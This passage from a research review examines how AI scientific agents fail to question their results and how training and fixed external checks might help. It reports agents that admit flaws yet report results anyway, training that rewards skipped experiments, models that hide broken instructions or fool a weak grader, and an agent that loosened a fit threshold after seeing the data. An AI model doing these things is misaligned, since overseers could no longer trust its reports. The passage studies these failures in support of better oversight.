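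The studies also look more contradictory than they are because they count differently. Ahmed and colleagues looked for corrections and chose representative examples, while Fei and colleagues looked for failures, and a single long run could easily contain both. If Organon met 20 faults in a run and had an independent 20% chance of correcting each one, it would correct at least one in 99% of runs. Researchers could measure how much each factor matters by planting the same faults in the same tasks, running one model with and without a score, and recording which faults it noticed, tested and acted on.

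### From simulations to real equipment

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks done entirely on computers. The exception is a task in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, where agents operated a real atomic force microscope, an instrument that maps a surface by touch. The team classed this as a procedural task. It tested whether the agents could take and analyse measurements, not whether they could discover that the instrument was giving misleading ones.

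Questioning a result is unusually easy in a simulation. The agent can repeat an experiment with almost no effort, nothing wears out, and the settings it controls are enough to find the answer. In a laboratory, checking a result may require a photograph of a microscope tip or a new batch of amine made without palladium. An agent that fails to run an easy test in a simulation is therefore unlikely to ask for a harder one in a laboratory. Success in a simulation is much weaker evidence of how the agent would behave in a laboratory, since it may never have had to think of a cause outside its list of settings.

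The failure rates shouldn't carry over to laboratories, because the designers of the drone games put a trap in most of them, whereas many laboratory runs may have no serious confounder. Laboratories can also build in controls and acceptance criteria that the drone games lack. But the limited evidence from real instruments shows similar behaviour. The agent with the bent microscope tip noticed that the current did not match the images but never proposed the right explanation.

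The drone scores are also too close together to predict which model would do best with real equipment. MBZUAI reports nearly all of them between 59% and 68%, and a typical model's score varied by 4 to 10 points. A direct comparison would involve planting known faults, such as a fading detector or a contaminated bottle, in a real laboratory and testing models that had already played the games. If two models caught 59% and 68% of the faults, each would have to be tested on about 230 faults for the difference to reach two standard errors.

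## Training agents to question their results, compared with external checks

An agent that admits a flaw and reports the result anyway may be doing what its training rewarded. Several groups have tried rewarding other behavior, such as making a sound decision about a doubtful claim, proposing a test that could refute a guess, or honestly reporting a shortcut. None of these studies trained an agent on faults planted in a physical laboratory, such as a contaminated bottle or a fading detector, so they provide only indirect evidence about catching hidden confounders.

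### Practising on simulated experiments

The closest attempt to train an agent to question its results used simulated laboratory data. In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely as the model attempts many tasks. In each problem, the agent receives a claimed treatment effect, the original data, a quality-control log and a budget for new experiments. It has to retain, revise or reject the claim, or declare the evidence insufficient, and it normally has to run a replication first.

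Some of these problems involve a confounder. For example, if a lab gives a drug to every animal in some cages and to none in the others, any difference between cages can look like an effect of the drug. The correct analysis compares cages rather than individual animals. Suppose each cage holds five animals and half of the variation between animals comes from their cages. Treating the animals as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, so a difference of 1.5 standard errors appears to be 2.6 standard errors.

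The agent earned a reward of 1 if a checking program accepted its whole answer and 0 otherwise. The program recalculated every analysis the agent cited and checked that the agent had compared the right units, excluded only data that the log justified excluding, and stayed within its budget. One version of the model trained on 384 replication problems. Another trained with a third of those problems replaced by a different task, deciding whether two measuring methods are interchangeable.

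| Test | Before training | Trained on replication only | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New replication problems | 22% | 72% | 58% |
| New method-comparison problems | 14% | 13% | 33% |
| Broader laboratory data analysis | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| Workflows based on real cancer studies | 45% | 45% | 55% |

Training on replication problems more than tripled success on new ones but didn't improve method comparison, which improved only when the training included it. Scores on broader analysis also rose, because the model finished more answers in the required format and length. On questions that the replication-trained model answered both before and after training, its accuracy stayed at about 64%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general model without this training, solved 45% of the replication problems under the same length limits, but scored 85% on the broader analysis when given more room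 to reason. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

Another of Lorup's experiments shows how rewarding correct answers can train an agent to skip experiments. It used expert iteration, which trains a model on its own successful attempts. In puzzles about hidden causal networks, the agent could change a variable or estimate its effect from observation alone. Before training, it answered 5 of 23 questions about joint effects without changing anything; after training, it did so for 19 of 24. Estimates from observation are close enough to count as correct in 7% to 16% of such puzzles, so the training probably reinforced lucky guesses. Lorup recommends training on a successful attempt only if the agent ran the necessary experiment.

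Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, trained models to analyse data that might contain faults. A language model wrote simulations with known answers, and the team planted missing values and extreme or impossible readings in some of the datasets. The models first learned from 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and then practised by reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 0.9 × e^(−|*z* − *z*\*|) + 0.1 if the conclusion is right

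Here *z* is the agent's p-value converted to standard errors, and *z*\* is the value from the correct analysis. Suppose the correct p-value is 0.30, but a few outliers lead the agent to report 0.001. Then *z*\* is 1.04 and *z* is 3.29, so the agent earns only 0.09. Reporting a p-value of 0.25 would have earned 0.90.

The team also tested the models on 425 tasks with real data, again planting faults in some of the datasets. The training carried over from simulated to real data: the smaller model's share of correct answers rose from 34% to 57% on clean data, but only from 12% to 23% on faulty data. Part of the gain came from running more analyses properly, as failures to do so fell from 44% of tasks to 9%.

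Miao and colleagues also describe a case where GPT-5.4 noticed outliers but still used a method that outliers distort, while their trained model switched to a rank-based method. An overseer would want this kind of improvement. But outliers are visible in the data table, and a confounder such as palladium contaminating an amine may not be, because the yields can look ordinary.

### Rewarding tests that could refute an idea

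A reward for the final answer doesn't show the agent which steps were useful. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, reward each step instead. Every task has a hidden plan of required steps, which can include diagnostic and robustness checks. If the plan has five steps, each one earns a sixth of the total reward, as does the final submission. Repeating a check earns nothing. They report that their model outperformed earlier ones on tests of hypothesis-driven data analysis.

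This rule prevents an agent from collecting rewards for needless checks, but it also discourages useful tests that the designers overlooked. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average across attempts at the same turn. If six of eight attempts complete a planned step on their third turn, the average reward for that turn is 0.125. An attempt that uses the turn to test an unlisted confounder receives zero, which is below average, so training makes that choice less likely.

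Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, trained models to look for counterexamples as a general habit. They used a classic psychology task in which a person learns that three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, fit a hidden rule, and tries to find the rule by proposing other triples and being told whether each one fits. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the person guesses "even numbers rising by two". The triple 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so the person can't learn from it that the guess is wrong. They can learn this from 1, 2, 3, which fits the hidden rule but not the guessed one.

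Language models mostly proposed triples that fitted their guess at the rule. Instructions to consider opposites or a second rule raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering. The researchers then fine-tuned models on behaviour produced under these instructions, so that they would seek counterexamples without being told to. The trained models also did better on the Blicket test, where the task is to find which objects activate a machine, and corrected more of their own wrong answers in mathematics. This is better evidence that the training carries over to other tasks than the simulated laboratories provide, although all of these tasks are short and have exact answers.

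More counterexample tests do not always help. With one of the instructions, Llama 3.3 went from 37 to 53 counterexample tests per 100 tests that fitted its guess, but its success rate went from 21% to 20%. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) explains that if the true rule is broader than the guess, only a test outside the guess can expose the mistake, whereas if the true rule is narrower, a test that the guess predicts will succeed can expose it.

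The Suzuki case was of the second kind, since only amine containing palladium worked. The decisive test used amine made with copper, which should also have worked if the original guess was right. Rewarding an agent for each negative control could instead have encouraged it to leave out the amine, which also removes the palladium and so can't show which of the two is responsible. It would be better to reward tests for which the rival explanations predict different results.

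### What failed experiments could teach

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the problem starts earlier, with the text that models learn from. Published papers leave out most failed attempts and much of what laboratory workers know from experience, such as which reagents vary between suppliers and which measurements show signs of a familiar artifact. They argue that a model trained on successful conclusions cannot learn how and when to abandon a hypothesis, and that more papers of the same kind will not fix this.

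The best evidence for training agents to question their results comes from a 2025 study by Toniato and colleagues. A model trained to predict chemical reactions, using 396,145 examples from US patents, was 52.9% accurate on one family of reactions. Fine-tuning on 22 successful reactions raised this only to 54.9%, but reinforcement learning with the same 22 successes and 748 failures raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning with the same failures, so failures helped most when successes were scarce. However, the researchers generated the failures artificially, and predicting reactions is different from doubting an experiment. The study doesn't show that a model trained on real laboratory failures would look for confounders in new work.

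The argument is most convincing for knowledge specific to one laboratory. It explains less about the palladium case, because chemists had published a very similar mistake 16 years earlier. Missing training data also cannot fully explain why agents ignore results they have just collected, as Ríos-García and colleagues observed in most of their traces. Even the microscope agent in Boston, which had learned from a human expert, missed the bent tip.

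Bisht and colleagues propose using scientific simulators as verifiers during training. An agent would make a prediction, the simulator would calculate the outcome, and the reward would depend on whether the two matched. This would give agents plenty of practice, including with failures that nobody publishes. But a simulator contains only the causes that someone has programmed. One that omits palladium could reward an agent for defending the metal-free mechanism, which the Hefei team's own calculations had supported. Training agents to catch contamination would require some simulators with hidden impurities and some without.

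Another proposal is for AI scientists to register every hypothesis in a public repository before any simulation or automated test, which software could do automatically. The repository would preserve failed attempts for later training and make it harder for an agent to try 20 hypotheses and report one. Registration alone would not expose a contaminated bottle, because the contaminant can produce the result the agent predicted. It would help more if each entry also listed rival explanations, such as the disordered compounds in the A-Lab case.

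### Confessing to shortcuts

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training for a different problem, in which a model can identify a shortcut it took but does not report it. After the main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a report that lists its instructions, how well it followed each one, and any uncertainties. Another model scores this report for honesty. An admission never lowers the reward for the main answer, so the model has less incentive to hide a fault.

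The company tested the model on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed in kind from those in its training. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its misbehaviour.

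In another experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The main answers got worse according to a stronger grader, but the confessions became more accurate. This is encouraging for research agents, since their scores will often be imperfect too.

Confessions could expose an agent that tried 20 methods and reported only the best, or one that had found its baseline was broken. They would do little to reveal a hidden confounder, because a model can only report problems it has detected. In OpenAI's tests, almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected.

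### When a reward for doubt goes wrong

Suppose 30% of an agent's positive results are artifacts, and after training it flags 80% of the artifacts but also 10% of the real effects. Out of 1,000 positive results, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Real effects | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The agent is right about 240 of its 310 flags, or 77%. Of the 690 results it does not flag, 60 are artifacts, or about 9%. That rate is much lower than the original 30%, but still too high for an overseer to accept every unflagged result.

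The figures depend on how common artifacts are. If only 5% of the results were artifacts, the same agent would flag 40 artifacts and 95 real effects, so only 30% of its flags would be right. Training in which half the experiments contain a planted fault could therefore make an agent too suspicious for a careful laboratory, where artifacts are rarer.

The reward also has to penalise false alarms. If the agent earns a point for each artifact it flags and loses nothing for a false alarm, its best strategy is to flag everything. It then earns 300 points, compared with 240 for the selective agent, but the overseer learns nothing from its warnings. In written reports, the equivalent would be a sentence in every paper saying that contamination cannot be ruled out. Even a penalty of a tenth of a point per false alarm makes selective flagging the better strategy, since flagging everything then earns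 230 points and the selective agent earns 233. With a penalty of *c* points, flagging a result raises the expected score only if the probability of an artifact is above *c*/(1 + *c*), so a penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%.

Rewarding an agent for each control it runs encourages needless controls, which use up samples and instrument time. Extra controls also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a sound experiment has a 5% chance of failing any one control by bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent controls. In Lorup's replication problems, the agent has a fixed budget and is scored only on whether it reaches a justified decision, which avoids some of these problems.

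An agent can also learn patterns in how the faults are planted. If every planted contaminant causes a sudden rise in yield, the agent may learn to doubt sudden rises and miss a contaminant that was present from the first run. Testing it on new examples of the same fault would not reveal this. Designers should test the agent on kinds of fault that were left out of training, for example by training on drift and contamination and testing on damaged equipment. They should also include surprising results that are real, so that the agent has to investigate before rejecting them.

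### Fixed tests for claims about brain scans

Another approach is to take the final decision away from the agent. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, did this for claims based on brain scans. A language model writes an analysis plan, and the software locks it before calculating any results. Fixed code then applies up to five tests:

- The result must remain significant after a correction for every analysis the agent tried.
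- The analysis must adjust for any difference between the groups in site, scanner, magnetic field strength or processing software.
- The sample must be large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect.
- At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses must agree.
- The effect must appear again in an independent group of people.

The least demanding standard, Screen, uses the first two tests. Replicate adds the last one, and Full requires all five.

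The team built 150 negative controls, each a claim with a deliberate flaw. In 42 of them, for example, the groups being compared came mostly from different scanning sites. The team also used 46 claims that experts had judged against published studies, 31 supported and 15 unsupported. The table shows the share of each kind of claim that different methods accepted.

| Method | Flawed controls | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
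|---|---|---|---|
| Simple significance test in every dataset | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| One language-model judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| Panel of three language-model critics | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |

Most of CONFIRM's advantage comes from the site-confounded controls. The language-model judge and critics received the figures linking site to group and still accepted most of these claims. Without its test for recorded confounders, the Full standard accepted 24% more of the controls. But on the claims from the literature, the Full standard did no better than the panel of critics. The overall rates for flawed controls therefore depend on how many site-confounded controls the team included, and they don't estimate how often CONFIRM would accept a false claim in practice.

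The stricter tests also reject many claims that may be true. In a larger set of claims that included brain-wide patterns, the Full standard accepted 41% of the 51 supported ones. Of those it rejected, 87% failed to replicate in the second group of people. Some of the published findings may be wrong, but a real effect can also fail to replicate in a small sample.

CONFIRM's explanations of why a claim failed helped an agent revise its work. GPT-5.5 received 215 rejected claims and could propose up to 15 new analyses for each.

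| Feedback to the agent | Revisions that passed | Original claims with a passing revision | Support in reserved data | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the claim failed | 49 | 9% | 7% | 765 |
| The agent's own critique | 54 | 11% | 9% | 1,301 |
| Which tests failed, and what must stay fixed | 70 | 11% | 17% | 653 |

The specific feedback did not rescue more of the original claims than self-criticism did, but the revisions held up better in data the agent had not used. In one case, CONFIRM rejected a claim that fluid-filled spaces in the brain grow with age, because different software versions had processed the scans of older and younger people. The agent added the software version to the analysis, and the new claim passed.

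The confounder test covers only four recorded variables, so it can miss others, such as head movement. If patients move their heads more than healthy volunteers do, this can distort the scans, and the same difference may well occur in the replication group. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that passing every test does not prove a claim is biologically true.

### Declining to report a value

An agent abstains when it reports no value because the data cannot support one. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Ogawa, 2026) tested abstention on 203 gallium oxide films from an earlier automated experiment. A script measured each film's quality by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of its light absorption over a narrow range. It reported a value only if the line explained at least 99.5% of the variation (*R*² ≥ 0.995).

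The script returned values for 183 films and failed on 20. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every spectrum. It could change a few fitting settings, up to three times per film, but could not alter the data or the definition of the quality measure. It recovered values for 16 of the 20 films and returned none for the other four. One of those four spectra had no clear absorption edge to fit.

In 13 of the 16 recoveries, the agent relaxed the *R*² threshold for accepting a fit, in some cases to 0.989. At that threshold, the fitted line can leave up to 1.1% of the variation unexplained, instead of 0.5%. The change may be reasonable, and the agent checked whether nearby fitting ranges gave similar values. But the agent made the change after seeing the data, and no independent measurement confirmed the recovered values, so an overseer should treat them as provisional.

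The agent also accepted all 183 values the script returned. Wakabayashi and Ogawa note that the study does not show whether the agent can recognise a fit that succeeds but gives a wrong value. For instance, if dirt on a film blocked the same fraction of light at every wavelength, the calculated absorption would be too high throughout. The film would appear lower in quality, but the line might still fit well. Adding such spectra to the 183 would be a good test.

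Abstention is especially useful in a self-driving lab, because a missing value wastes one film but a falsely good value can mislead the optimiser. Training should therefore reward an agent for abstaining only when the data are insufficient to answer the question. Lorup's problems do this by making "insufficient evidence" the only correct answer when the design leaves the analysis undetermined.

### Combining training with external checks

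In the flagging example, suppose an external check also catches 80% of artifacts and wrongly rejects 10% of real effects. The overseer applies it to the 690 results that the agent did not flag. If the check and the agent make independent mistakes, only 12 artifacts remain among 579 accepted results, or about 2%. If the check misses exactly the same artifacts as the agent, all 60 remain among 627 accepted results, or about 10%. An external check therefore helps most when it uses materials, instruments or data that the agent's result did not depend on, while a second language model reading the same report may add very little.

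A trained agent can direct expensive checks to the results most likely to be artifacts. By remaking the materials for only the 310 flagged results, the laboratory would test 240 of the 300 artifacts for less than a third of the cost of checking everything. It should also check a random sample of the unflagged results, since some of them are artifacts too. In a sample of 69, a tenth of the unflagged results, it would expect to find about six. An agent could also suggest a rival explanation that no fixed test covers, as the outside chemists did when they thought of palladium.

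External checks can improve training by supplying verified examples of real effects and artifacts. But once an agent has trained against a check, passing it is weaker evidence that a claim is true, as with the RNA designs that passed only the predictor the program had optimised against. A laboratory that trains its agent on CONFIRM's verdicts, for example, would need to hold some tests and datasets out of training and use them to decide which claims to accept.

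On present evidence, that decision should rest on external checks. Training has improved agents' performance on tasks similar to the practice problems and, to some extent, on other puzzles, but these studies have not shown that a trained agent can find an unfamiliar fault in a laboratory. CONFIRM's confounder test rejected every site-confounded control without that ability, because the scanning site was already recorded. Detecting an unrecorded confounder still requires a new measurement or a fresh batch of material, and an agent trained to request one at the right time would be valuable.
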